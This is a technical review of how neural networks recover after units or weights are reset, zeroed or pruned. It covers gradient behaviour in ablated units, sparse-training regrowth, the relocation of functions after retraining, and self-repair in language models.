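Doubling or quadrupling the width of the layers helped only slightly, and the wider agents still did far worse than ReDo agents of normal width. The share of dormant units was about the same in wide and narrow networks, so much of the added capacity went unused. Spare capacity seems to help learning only if its units can respond to training.

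Resets can also target individual weights. *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning* (2026) describes a method that Hernandez-Garcia and others proposed in 2025. The method scores every weight, then either redraws the least useful ones from their initial distribution or sets them to its mean. That mean is usually zero, in which case the second option is the same as ablating the weights. So zeroing weights can preserve plasticity, provided that the network was making little use of them and that they remain trainable.

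A gentler approach, used in *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023), adds a penalty on the distance between the current and initial weights throughout training. This gradually resets unused weights, because weights with little effect on the loss drift back to their initial values while the others stay where training put them. The method adds only one hyperparameter and reduced plasticity loss more than an ordinary L2 penalty did.

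Resetting an entire layer doesn't require measuring which weights are useful, but it discards the useful ones along with the rest, so the network has to relearn whatever the layer did. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) also tried resetting each weight with a probability of one half. This worked no better than resetting the last layers.

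### Recovery when the old data remain

Nikishin and colleagues wanted to correct reinforcement-learning agents that had fitted their earliest experience too closely. In an extreme demonstration, they made 100,000 updates on an agent's first 100 experiences and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million more experiences. In another test, they gave the data collected by a failing agent to a new agent with random weights. The new agent learned quickly, which showed that the data were adequate and the old network had lost the ability to learn from them.

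Their remedy was to periodically reset some or all of an agent's layers while keeping its replay buffer, a store of past experience that the agent continues to train on. One of their algorithms, SAC, learned to control simulated bodies from numerical descriptions of each body's state. They reinitialized all of SAC's networks and optimizers every 200,000 steps. On a running task with a cheetah-like body, performance dropped at each reset and returned to its previous level within a few thousand steps.

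The agent recovered the skill because the replay buffer still held the data it had learned from. A residual trace can't explain the recovery, because none of the trained weights survived. In a test with another algorithm, DrQ, the researchers reset the last layers and also emptied the buffer, and the agent had to learn almost from scratch. The quick return of a removed capability is therefore not good evidence of a residual trace if the later training includes the old data.

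The agent also made 32 gradient updates per step, so 3,000 steps of recovery would amount to 96,000 updates. The recovery was quick compared with the time needed to collect new experience, but it might not seem quick when measured in gradient updates.

Overall, the resets often improved performance as well as restoring it. Across a set of control tasks, and with the best settings for each version, SAC's average score rose from 501 to 656. For DrQ, which learned from images and had the last three of its seven layers reset, it rose from 569 to 762. (Both averages leave out the top and bottom quarters of the results.)

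For a third algorithm, SPR, which played Atari games, resetting the final layer worked best, and resetting the whole network noticeably hurt performance. The researchers suggest that the earlier layers contain much of what an Atari agent has learned. If so, SPR recovered by using both replayed data and what the remaining layers had learned.

Resets also helped less, or not at all, when the network had less damage to repair. With 32 updates per step, SAC scored 301 without resets and 651 with them. With one update per step, it scored 500 without resets and 401 with them, although the margins of error overlap.

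### A robot test from 2026

Researchers have since adapted unit resets to other uses. *CBPNet* (2025) uses them in a network designed for small devices, and *Revisiting Clustering of Neural Bandits* (2025) uses them in systems that learn which options to offer to changing groups of users. The latter also proves that, under its assumptions, resetting the least useful units keeps the weights close to a fresh initialization. Staying close to initialization does not guarantee better performance, and a recent test on simulated robots produced mixed results.

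*An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues, 2026) started with trained robot controllers and kept training them on one experience at a time, with no replay buffer. After 500,000 steps, the researchers changed the robot or its goal and trained for another 1.5 million steps. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts after the change, averaged over five runs, with and without continual backpropagation.

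| Change | Peak, without | Peak, with | Mean, without | Mean, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, broken leg | 96.8 | 92.0 | 74.7 | 69.7 |
| Four-legged robot, new goal | 65.6 | 60.4 | 18.1 | 24.6 |
| Four-legged robot, slippery floor | 36.8 | 34.4 | 9.7 | 14.7 |
| Robot arm pushing a cube, new goal | 49.6 | 39.6 | 23.4 | 11.0 |
| Humanoid carrying a box, impaired joints | 14.8 | 15.2 | 5.9 | 6.7 |

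Continual backpropagation did not clearly raise the peak in any scenario, and it halved the mean success rate on the cube task. It raised the mean in two of the three tests with the four-legged robot, but by about as much as the results varied between runs. When the goal changed, the controller with resets was the first to make a meaningful recovery, but it had also become worse than any other controller during the initial period, before anything had changed. Layer normalization gave a higher mean than continual backpropagation in every test except the one with the broken leg.

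How Vitchutripop and colleagues chose which units to replace may explain some of the harm. Their networks used the tanh activation, which outputs values between −1 and 1 and barely responds to changes in its input near those extremes. To favour units that could still change, they replaced |h| in the utility formula with 1 − h². This gives a very low score to a unit that switches between −1 and 1, even though such a unit may carry important information. The algorithm could therefore have replaced units that the controller needed. The controller had no stored data to retrain on, so it could repair the damage only from new experience.

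### From unused units to important ones

Continual backpropagation and ReDo replace units that do little, but capability removal targets the units that contribute most to a capability, such as Korean in a bilingual model. Sokar and colleagues came closest to comparing these choices directly. Every 1,000 steps, they reset a fixed share of an agent's units, choosing the least active, the most active or random ones. Performance collapsed when they reset the most active or random units.

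This result may not apply to capability removal. The researchers reset units repeatedly, whereas a developer might do so once and then repair the remaining skills. They also chose units for their activity on the whole task, not for their importance to one skill. Because they measured performance in the game, the collapse could have happened because the resets kept destroying what the agents had learned, because the agents became less able to learn, or both.

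Whether a unit counts as unused also depends on the data. A unit in the bilingual model that responds only to Korean may have high utility on a mixture of both languages but almost none on English alone. With η = 0.99, 500 updates on English would reduce its earlier utility by more than 99 percent. If a developer trained the model on English with continual backpropagation, the algorithm would treat Korean-only units as unused and start to replace them. At one replacement every 200 updates, replacing 50 such units in a layer would take about 10,000 updates. Units that serve both languages would keep their utility and could retain a trace of Korean.

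Resetting such cleanly separated units should do little damage to the model's English, as with resetting dormant units. Resetting shared units is more likely to cause a collapse like the one Sokar and colleagues observed, and the model would probably need retraining on English.

The effect on plasticity should depend on what happens to the emptied units. If a mask keeps them at zero, there is no reason to expect the rest of the network to learn faster, since deleting dormant units did not improve Sokar and colleagues' agents. If the developer gives them random incoming weights and leaves them trainable, they may help the model learn, especially if long training had slowed its learning. As with any freed capacity, the benefit should extend to both Korean and a control skill. A model that was already learning well may gain nothing, as happened with SAC at one update per step.

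These experiments do not measure whether a reset unit returns to its old function. Accuracy and reward describe the whole network, and either can recover while different units perform the old function. The experiments also do not compare relearning a lost skill with learning an equally difficult new one after the same reset. The ImageNet sequence tests new tasks, while Nikishin and colleagues' agents return to an old one. It would be useful to test whether SPR's earlier layers, which were not reset, help the agent relearn the same game more than they help it learn a different one. If so, that would suggest the layers retain a trace of the lost skill.

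## What gradient descent does with an ablated unit

An ablated unit may return to its old function, take on a new one or never learn again. The outcome depends largely on which of its weights are zero when training resumes, because those weights determine the gradients it receives.

### The gradients of a single unit

Take a hidden unit with output h = f(a · x), where x is its input, a its incoming weights and f its activation function, and leave out the constant term for now. The unit contributes b·h to a unit in the next layer, where b is its outgoing weight. Let δ be the error signal at that next unit, the derivative of the loss with respect to its summed input. The chain rule gives

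∂L/∂b = δ · f(a · x)

∂L/∂a = δ · b · f′(a · x) · x

Suppose a unit contributes b · f(a · x) to the output, where f(0) = 0, and ablation sets both a and b to zero. The gradient for b is proportional to f(a · x), which is zero, and the gradient for a is proportional to b, which is also zero. Gradient descent therefore leaves both weights at zero at every step, whatever the data, even though they are not frozen. Ordinary weight decay also leaves them at zero, but regenerative regularization would pull them back towards their random initial values.

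If only one side of the unit is zero, that side still receives a gradient through the other. Suppose a linear unit, f(z) = z, always has an input of 1 and should output 6. The loss is ½(ab − 6)², and training has reached a = 2 and b = 3. A developer ablates the unit by setting only a to zero, then resumes training on the same target with a step size of 0.1. The error is −6 and the gradient for a is −6 × 3 = −18, so the first step raises a to 1.8. The gradient for b is zero, so b stays at 3 and the output after that step is 5.4. The table compares this with other ways of ablating the unit.

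| Removal | Starting a | Starting b | Output after 1 step | After 3 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero a only | 0 | 3 | 5.4 | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Zero b only | 2 | 0 | 2.4 | 6.03 | 6.00 |
| Zero both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reset | 0.1 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.042 | 6.07 |

In this example, the output after one step is 0.6 times the square of the surviving weight, so a surviving weight of 3 gives 900 times as much output as a fresh weight of 0.1. The reset unit starts with a small incoming weight and a zero outgoing weight, as it would under continual backpropagation. It still catches up within ten steps, because growth in each weight speeds up growth in the other.

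The reset unit recovers its old output, but both its weights end near 2.45 instead of returning to 2 and 3. Comparing weights before and after could therefore miss that a function has returned.

### What a surviving weight preserves

With one input and one output, a surviving weight helps the unit learn any target. If the target changed from 6 to −6, the unit with b = 3 would reach −5.4 in one step, so the surviving weight would be useful capacity but not a trace of any particular target.

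Zeroing only a unit's incoming or outgoing weights can leave a trace of its function in the other set, and this trace is more specific in real units because they have many weights. Suppose a unit in the bilingual model has an outgoing weight of 3 to a unit that promotes Korean tokens and 0 to one that promotes Thai tokens. The gradient for its incoming weights sums b·δ over the units it feeds, so an error of −6 on the Korean side contributes −18, while the same error on the Thai side contributes nothing. Surviving outgoing weights thus preserve the effect the unit had. Surviving incoming weights preserve what the unit responds to, so if it was active on Korean text and silent on Thai, its outgoing weights will get a gradient from Korean examples and none from Thai ones.

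Outgoing weights alone can affect how fast a unit learns. *GradMax* (Evci, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2022) enlarges a network during training by adding units with zero incoming weights. It chooses their outgoing weights, at a fixed overall size, to maximize the gradient on the incoming weights. When a small network was trained to imitate another, this lowered the training loss compared with random initialization, and the advantage lasted for over 500 steps. A compact image network grown this way reached 68.6 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 66.9 percent with random initialization and 70.8 percent for a network that was full-sized from the start. Outgoing weights left over from Korean could have a similar effect on relearning Korean, although *GradMax* tested only new units.

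### ReLU, GELU, gated units and attention heads

The linear example is misleading for ReLU. ReLU's slope is undefined at exactly zero, where software normally sets it to 0. If a developer zeroes a ReLU unit's incoming weights and constant term, its input is exactly zero on every example, and neither its incoming nor its outgoing weights get a gradient. The removal that was quickest to reverse in the linear case is therefore permanent. Evci and colleagues had to set the slope at zero to 1 for GradMax to work. If the developer zeroes the incoming weights but leaves the constant term, a positive term makes the unit give the same output for every input and still pass gradients, while a negative term keeps the unit dead. Zeroing only the outgoing weights leaves the unit easy to revive, because those weights get a gradient from every example that activates it.

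GELU, a smooth activation function common in language models, is zero at zero but has a slope of ½ there. A GELU unit with only its incoming weights zeroed therefore gets half the gradient of a linear one. With b = 3 and the same target, its output after one step is about 2.2 instead of 5.4. If both its incoming and outgoing weights are zeroed, it still gets no gradient, so gradient descent can't change those weights.

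Many recent language models use gated units, which multiply two signals to give h = f(g · x)(u · x), where g and u are separate sets of incoming weights. The usual choice of f is again zero at zero with a slope of ½. The gradient for each of g, u and the outgoing weights contains a factor from each of the other two. If only one set is zero, it still gets a gradient and the unit can recover. If any two are zero, all three gradients vanish. Zeroing g and u therefore prevents gradient descent from restoring the unit, even if its outgoing weights are left intact.

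An attention head works in a similar way. It uses queries and keys to decide how much weight to give each earlier token, averages the tokens' value vectors with those weights, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. Zeroing both the value and output matrices makes every gradient in the head zero, including those for the queries and keys. Zeroing the output matrix alone leaves the attention pattern intact, and gradient descent can update the output matrix at the next step. Zeroing only the query and key matrices leaves the head active but makes it spread its attention evenly. The head can't relearn a more selective pattern because the gradient for the queries depends on the keys and vice versa, but its value and output matrices keep training.

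Larger components follow the same rule. In *Exact Network Surgery*, Khemais (2026) inserted a new transformer block into a small trained language model and multiplied the block's contribution by a learned scalar, the gate. When the gate and the block's output matrices both started at zero, the gradients in the block were exactly zero for all 600 training steps. When only the gate started at zero, the gate moved at the first step and the rest of the block got gradients at the second. When only the output matrices started at zero, the matrices got a gradient immediately. The loss curves of the three runs were nearly indistinguishable because the rest of the model kept learning. A developer watching only the loss would not notice that the block wasn't training.

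A non-zero gradient doesn't guarantee that a unit will learn as well as its neighbours. *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity* (Lillo and Cheney, 2026) studied image classifiers in which some units kept their random initial weights until they were activated partway through training. These late units were about as active as the established ones but got much weaker gradients throughout the training period that followed. The disadvantage was small in simple networks and greater when units were activated more often within a fixed training budget.

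The location of the late units also mattered. Lillo and Cheney compared networks that had gained units with networks that had reached the same size by losing them, then retrained both on shuffled class labels. When only the final classifier had gained or lost units, the growing network learned faster at first, reaching 25 percent accuracy after 500 steps while the shrinking one reached 16 percent, and both finished near 51 percent. When every stage of the network had gained or lost units, the growing network finished at 41.9 percent and the shrinking one at 46.2 percent. Reinitialized units deep in a network may therefore contribute less to relearning than their number suggests.

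### Masks, leftover momentum and adapters

A mask that stays on during training can keep a unit from contributing by covering either its incoming or its outgoing weights. (For the incoming weights, this again assumes f(0) = 0 and no constant term.) The effect also depends on how the developer implements the mask. Some code multiplies the weights by the mask whenever the model runs but keeps the original values in storage, so removing the mask restores the capability at once, without any training. Other code only sets the gradients of the chosen weights to zero, so the optimizer may still change them.

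A unit whose weights have all been set to zero can start growing again under an optimizer with momentum, which updates weights using a running average of past gradients. Suppose the update is v ← 0.9v + gradient, followed by θ ← θ − 0.1v, and v is −1 for both weights of the linear unit when the developer zeroes them. The new gradients are zero, but v only shrinks to −0.9, so both weights move to 0.09. From then on their gradients are non-zero, and the unit grows much like a reset one. Khemais therefore limits the proof that a doubly zeroed block stays dead to optimizers whose averages start at zero. Clearing the optimizer's state at the time of ablation prevents this regrowth.

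A fresh optimizer also changes the speed of recovery. Adam's first update is about as large as the step size, however large the gradient is. With a step size of 0.1, the outputs in the worked example after one step would be 0.3 with weight a zeroed, 0.2 with weight b zeroed, 0 with both zeroed, and 0.01 after the reset. The surviving weight's advantage over the reset falls from a factor of 900 to 30.

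The averages can also affect whether a network keeps using new capacity. In another experiment by Khemais, a new block started with its gate at 1, and training gradually shrank the gate. The gate shrank 7 to 12 times more slowly when the block's average of squared gradients started at the level of the layer after it instead of at zero. Each setting was run only once. Lillo and Cheney tried copying optimizer state from established units to new ones and temporarily enlarging the new units' updates, but neither consistently improved accuracy.

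Low-rank adapters, a common way to fine-tune with fewer resources, affect ablated units differently than ordinary fine-tuning does. An adapter freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. A usually starts random and B starts at zero. If only the matrix leading into a layer has an adapter, a unit with zero outgoing weights can never recover, because those weights are frozen.

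If the matrices on both sides have adapters, a unit can recover even when its incoming and outgoing weights have both been zeroed. In ordinary fine-tuning, the gradient for a unit's outgoing weights depends on that unit's own output, which is zero. The gradient for B in the outgoing adapter depends on the outputs of all the units in the layer, so the live units can make B non-zero. The product BA then gives every unit in the layer some outgoing weight, including the dead one. At the next step, the dead unit's incoming adapter gets a gradient too, unless the unit uses ReLU, whose slope of 0 at zero blocks it. How much units revived this way would help with relearning is an empirical question. A developer who wants to keep the units empty has to mask W + BA, since a mask on W alone doesn't cover BA.

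### Whether sparse training regrows the same connections

Zeroing a single connection between two live units is much easier to reverse than zeroing a whole unit. The gradient for a missing connection is the sender's output multiplied by the receiver's error signal, and neither requires the connection's weight to be non-zero. This is why the zeroed weights in PackNet can learn a new task. Dynamic sparse training also uses this property. It keeps only a fraction of a network's connections at any time and repeatedly swaps some of them for others.

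*Rigging the Lottery* (Evci, Gale and colleagues, 2019) introduced a widely used version called RigL. Every 100 steps, RigL drops the smallest weights, at first 30 percent of those in use. It then computes the gradient for every missing connection and adds back the same number of connections where the gradient is largest, each with a starting weight of zero. With 90 percent of connections missing, an ImageNet classifier reached 72.0 percent accuracy with RigL, 69.6 percent with random regrowth and 65.8 percent with a fixed set of connections. The gradient therefore seems to be a useful guide to which missing connections would help.

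RigL's gradient-based rule for adding connections does not favor a unit that has lost all of its own, because the gradient for every connection into or out of that unit is zero. In a test on handwritten digits, many units ended up without incoming or outgoing connections, although unneeded units might have lost them anyway.

RigL allows a connection to return in the same update that dropped it, but Evci and colleagues expect dropped connections to have small gradients, because a weight that gets large gradients seldom stays small. Other methods make return more likely. *Adaptive Sparse Structure Development with Pruning and Regeneration for Spiking Neural Networks* (2022) describes a method that restores removed connections whose gradients stay among the largest for several epochs.

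Some evidence suggests that regrowth tends to revisit a limited set of connections. Huang, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Sparse Training via Balancing the Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*, looked at missing connections that would become important by the 2,000th step of training an image classifier. At the 1,000th step, gradient-based regrowth failed to select more than 90 percent of them in 12 of the network's 16 convolutional layers, so a connection's current gradient is an imperfect sign of its later importance. Their remedy raises the scores of connections that have rarely been in use.

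*Do We Actually Need Dense Over-Parameterization?* (2021) measures the share of all possible connections that have been active at some point in training, which can be used to count how many additions restore old connections. Suppose a layer has 10,000 possible connections, uses 1,000 at a time and replaces 100 of them in each of 50 updates, for a total of 5,000 additions. If 20 percent of the possible connections have ever been active, including the initial 1,000, then 1,000 additions were new and the other 4,000 restored connections that the network had used before.

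The clearest case of removed connections repeatedly returning comes from a method that ignores gradients and predicts which connections to add from the pattern of those that remain. Zhang, Cerretti and colleagues (2025) report in *Brain network science modelling of sparse neural networks enables Transformers and LLMs* that, in earlier work, the removed and regrown connections overlapped heavily within a few epochs. In their own test on a language model with 60 million parameters, always choosing the top-ranked connections yielded no new ones after about 1,000 steps, while random regrowth continued to add them. The surviving structure can evidently restore the same connections, but here the growth rule made it do so by design.

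Sparse training methods mostly drop the weakest connections, whereas capability removal cuts ones that matter. If a developer cuts an important connection between two live units and then trains on Korean, the gradient at that connection is likely to be large and to push it back towards its old value. Results from sparse training may therefore understate how readily an ablated connection returns.

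It is less clear what returning to the same place would mean for whole units. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the order of units in a layer makes no difference to the network. If a developer replaces all the weights of 50 units with random ones, any of those units could take over the function of any other. A function can be tied to a particular unit only if some of that unit's connections survive.

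### Unusable, neutral and primed capacity

An ablated unit can thus be in one of three conditions when training resumes. It is unusable if a mask holds it at zero or if the gradients for both its incoming and outgoing weights vanish. It is neutral if the developer has replaced all its weights with random ones, in which case it can learn Korean or Thai about equally well. It is primed if its surviving incoming or outgoing weights still match the removed capability, so that Korean data revive it faster than other data do.

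Comparing masked and unmasked networks can therefore be misleading. If the developer zeroes both sides of each Korean unit, clears the optimizer and fine-tunes all the weights in the ordinary way, the emptied units stay at zero with or without the mask, so both networks will relearn Korean at the same speed. A researcher might conclude that freed capacity doesn't affect relearning, when neither network could use the freed capacity. Reinitializing the units in one of the networks would make the comparison informative. If only one side of each unit were zero, the unmasked network might relearn faster, but the cause could be the surviving weights rather than the extra capacity.

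## Where the function goes when an ablated network is retrained

If researchers ablate the units a function depends on and retrain the network on the same task, the function usually comes back. It may return to the ablated units, move to surviving units that did related work, or spread across the network. Recovered performance alone doesn't show which of these happened, so some experiments also measure which units the function depends on before and after retraining.

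In an early experiment that measured only performance, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019, *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*) ablated part of VGG-19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They zeroed the incoming weights and constant terms of a quarter of the filters in one layer. (A filter is a unit that a convolutional network applies at every position in an image.) They then froze the layers before the damaged one and retrained the rest on the full training set of 1.2 million images. After one pass, the network's top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true class is among its five best guesses, was within 1 percentage point of its original value.

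Further rounds of ablation and retraining covered about 80 percent of the layer's filters, and accuracy still recovered to within 4 points. If the ablated filters stayed off during retraining, as the researchers assume, the network could work with only a small part of the layer. But 1.2 million images are also enough for a network to learn a good deal that is new.

### Pruning the neurons for place names

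Lo and colleagues also looked for where the function had gone. They fine-tuned three small language models (DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2) to mark the names of people, places and organizations in text. They ranked every neuron by how much its average activation on place names differed from its average on other tokens, then zeroed the weights of the top half and retrained each model on the original task. The table gives F1 for all types of name, averaged over three runs. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses names or marks the wrong words.

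| Stage | DistilBERT, place neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, place neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all of its ability after pruning and regained most of it within two epochs (passes through the data) of retraining. To locate the recovered function, Lo and colleagues ranked the neurons again and counted those in the upper half of the ranking, which they call salient. Before pruning, the last of DistilBERT's seven layers (counting the embeddings) had 22.1 percent of the salient neurons, the largest share of any layer. After retraining, its share was 9.0 percent, and the share in layer 4, two layers earlier, had risen from 13.5 to 20.1 percent. In GPT-2,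 which has more layers, the salient neurons became more evenly spread across layers.

Lo and colleagues also compared the words that activated each neuron most strongly before pruning and after retraining. One DistilBERT neuron originally responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian", among other words. After two epochs of retraining it responded to "Damascus" and "Maltese", and after eight it also responded to "Bronze" again. Neurons that came to respond strongly to place names tended to have had related meanings before, and Lo and colleagues suggest that they were "primed" for relearning. These neurons survived pruning, so the priming would be a residual trace and not depend on freed capacity.

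### Weak points in the evidence for relocation

The speed of recovery is hard to interpret because the retraining data were plentiful, with 14,987 sentences and 7,140 labelled place names in the full training set. DistilBERT first learned the task in only three epochs on this set, so regaining most of it in two is not clearly fast.

The pruning also affected much more than place names. In one DistilBERT run, F1 on place names fell from 0.959 to 0.049, but F1 on all names fell just as far. Pruning the neurons for people's names instead again dropped the overall score below 0.04. Removing half of the neurons destroyed the model's ability to mark names of any kind, so its recovery is weak evidence about how a model relearns place names in particular.

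In DistilGPT2, random pruning halved the F1 score, while concept pruning, which removed the place neurons, lowered it by only 11 percent. If the ranking had found the neurons that the task relied on most, concept pruning should have done more damage than random pruning. It did less, possibly because almost none of the top-ranked neurons were in the first layer. Concept pruning therefore left that layer nearly intact, while random pruning probably removed about half of it. The model may have recovered faster after concept pruning only because it was less damaged. Both versions also ended above their original scores, which suggests that the model had not finished learning before pruning. An unpruned model might have improved as much with the same extra training.

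The evidence that the concept moved to earlier layers is even weaker. Lo and colleagues describe their layer figures as percentages within each layer, adjusted for the number of surviving neurons, but the figures add up to 100 across all layers, so they may be each layer's share of all the salient neurons in the network. If so, and if the layers are equally wide, pruning removed about 77 percent of the neurons in DistilBERT's last layer. The remaining neurons in that layer would make up only 6.5 percent of the neurons left in the network but 9.0 percent of the salient ones, so the last layer would still be overrepresented among salient neurons.

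The distribution of salient neurons in DistilGPT2 before pruning is uncertain. One of the paper's tables puts 25.8 percent of them in the last layer, and another puts 7.0 percent there. The two figures should roughly agree, because both tables describe the same kind of unpruned model.

The link to related meanings is also weak, as Lo and colleagues acknowledge. In DistilGPT2, most neurons kept similar meanings whether or not they came to respond to place names. In the test with people's names, the two DistilBERT layers that responded most strongly to names after retraining had the lowest average similarity to their earlier meanings, at 0.11 and 0.04 on a scale where 1 means identical.

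Functions can move within a network during training even without ablation. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on a range of tasks. For each task, they tracked the circuit, which is the set of components and connections that produces the behaviour. They measured each connection's effect on the output and added up how much these effects changed during training. The circuits shifted substantially, even for tasks the models already performed well, and attention components shifted more than feed-forward ones. A function found in a new place after ablation and retraining might therefore have moved there anyway. Checking this requires giving an unablated copy of the network the same training.

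Lo and colleagues' experiment does not show whether the zeroed neurons helped the network recover. Their pseudocode sets the weights to zero but does not mention a mask to keep them there during retraining. If they zeroed both the incoming and outgoing weights, gradient descent could not have revived the neurons even without a mask.

### Face and object filters in one network

*Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Miao and Dobs, 2025) tests reuse more directly. Miao and Dobs used VGG16, an image network trained to recognize 1,714 people's faces and 423 object categories. For each task, they identified the 20 percent of filters in the last convolutional layer whose removal did the most harm. Ablating the face filters cut face accuracy from 92.54 to 30.45 percent, a drop of 62.09 points, although the paper gives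 it as 59.80. The figures for ablating the object filters are consistent, with object accuracy falling 31.15 points from 52.34 percent. The discrepancy in the face figures is probably too small to change the main findings, but the researchers use the drop as a baseline for later comparisons.

The filters were ablated either once, before retraining, or continuously throughout it, and the network was retrained on one task or both. Face accuracy returned to its original level or higher whenever retraining included faces, even if the face filters stayed off permanently. It also recovered when both the face and object filters stayed off. It declined only when retraining left out faces.

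Miao and Dobs tested whether the network had reused the old filters after a single ablation by ablating them again at the end of retraining. If a filter has resumed its old function, removing it should do as much harm as it did originally. Removing the old object filters did about as much harm as before, whether the network had retrained on objects alone or on both tasks. The network relied on the old face filters more after retraining on both tasks than after retraining on faces alone. Miao and Dobs suggest that competition between tasks leads a network to reuse specialized filters, and that object recognition has the same effect on its own because it is the harder task.

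Surviving connections could also explain the reuse. If the emptied filters had kept no trace of their former roles, either task could have taken over any of them, and there would be little reason for the old object filters to become so important to the object task again. Miao and Dobs do not specify which weights they zeroed. But the filters became active again, which a ReLU filter cannot do by gradient descent if all its incoming weights and its constant term are zero. Some of the original connections therefore probably survived and led the filters back to their former roles.

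Under permanent ablation, the network must have recovered by using its other parts, but it isn't clear which. The twelve convolutional layers before the damaged one had already learned to process faces, and retraining may only have had to route their signals through other filters. Miao and Dobs did not identify the filters that became responsive to faces. Removing the object filters harmed object recognition about as much as before, so they infer that the face task did not take over those filters. A more direct test would be to remove the object filters and measure face recognition, since a filter can serve both tasks.

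### Corrupted circuits that re-form in place

A function seems more likely to return to its old components if the removal leaves their weights largely intact. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, studied how GPT-2-small completes sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to". In this task, called indirect object identification, the right answer is the name that appears only once, here "Rebecca". Earlier researchers had traced the circuit for the task, in which some attention heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

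Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned the model without ablating these heads, using altered sentences that ended either with an unrelated name or with the repeated one. When the repeated name was the target, the model's raw score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one fell from 3.55 to −11.06 in five epochs. Head 9 in layer 9, a main name mover, now promoted the repeated name and suppressed the right one.

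The researchers then retrained the corrupted models on the original sentences. Head 9 regained its old role and performed it more strongly than before. Other parts of the original circuit also re-formed, and some new components joined them. The circuits they found accounted for 95 to 96 percent of the retrained models' performance. They found a similar recovery on a second task, in which the model completes a span of years with a later year.

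This procedure emptied no units, so freed capacity cannot explain the function's return. The original circuit also still partly worked in at least one example. After three epochs of training towards unrelated names, the correct name "Mary" still scored 21.70, just ahead of "Elizabeth" at 21.40. The experiment is closer to unlearning by further training than to ablation, and it suggests that a circuit suppressed in this way can be restored in its original location.

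A network can recover from even a very small ablation without restoring the original weight. In the forum post *Superweight Surgery*, an independent researcher zeroed one unusually important weight in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, which raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 17 to 2,884. The researcher then trained a correction to the row that had contained the weight, using the intact model's outputs as the target. After 400 steps, the correction had undone about 93 percent of the increase in loss. It was spread over tens of weights and did not simply restore the deleted value. This was a single informal experiment, and it damaged the model generally rather than removing a specific capability.

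### Compensation before any training

Networks can also recover part of a function immediately, without changing their weights. In this effect, called self-repair, later components change their output because the ablation has changed their input. Self-repair can reveal surviving structure that training could build on, but it is distinct from regrowth, which requires training.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated one attention layer at a time in a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the answer, and some feed-forward layers that normally lowered the score of the model's top answer lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. The model compensated in this way even though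 it had trained without dropout, which had earlier been suggested as the reason models learn to do so.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair in several families of models when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it even overcorrected. Part of it came from normalization. Removing a head usually makes the network's combined signal smaller, so dividing by its size leaves the remaining contributions larger. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after ablation, the score of the right token changes by

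(S/S′ − 1) · score + (S/S′) · (change in the head's contribution)

Suppose the score is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. This kind of repair doesn't require any other component to be able to perform the head's function. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

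Other self-repair does involve components with the relevant ability. In GPT-2-small's circuit for indirect objects, the right name normally leads by 2.57. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating the three main name movers changes this lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the name movers and backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Rushing and Nanda also found that the backups begin to copy names when given the input that the main name movers normally get. The backups evidently have the skill already but use it little while the main heads are working.

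There is disagreement over how much of self-repair consists of backups taking over. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components were already opposing the ablated one, and that ablation merely releases this opposition. They tested four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons from its normal value (λ = 1) through no signal (λ = 0) to the signal for the opposite answer (λ = −1). They modelled a later component's contribution to the right answer as

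E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is its contribution when the signal is absent and γ is its response to the signal. With own = 1 and γ = −3, the component contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 after the signal is removed. It appears to switch on, but it has followed the same rule throughout.

Of the 81 later components the signal could reach, 68 responded to it reliably, and 52 of those had a negative γ. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well. However, Ahmad and colleagues selected components with links to words for truth and falsity, so these proportions may not be typical. Normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate for ordinary text. How much each mechanism matters probably depends on the task and on what researchers ablate.

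A backup that can perform the ablated function is a residual trace that retraining could strengthen, whereas a component that merely stops opposing the function may offer much less to build on. When Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned an intact model on the original indirect-object sentences, one backup head became a name mover, and its contribution to the right answer rose from 0.4 to 1.8. None of the self-repair experiments retrained an ablated model, so they don't show whether backups lead its recovery.

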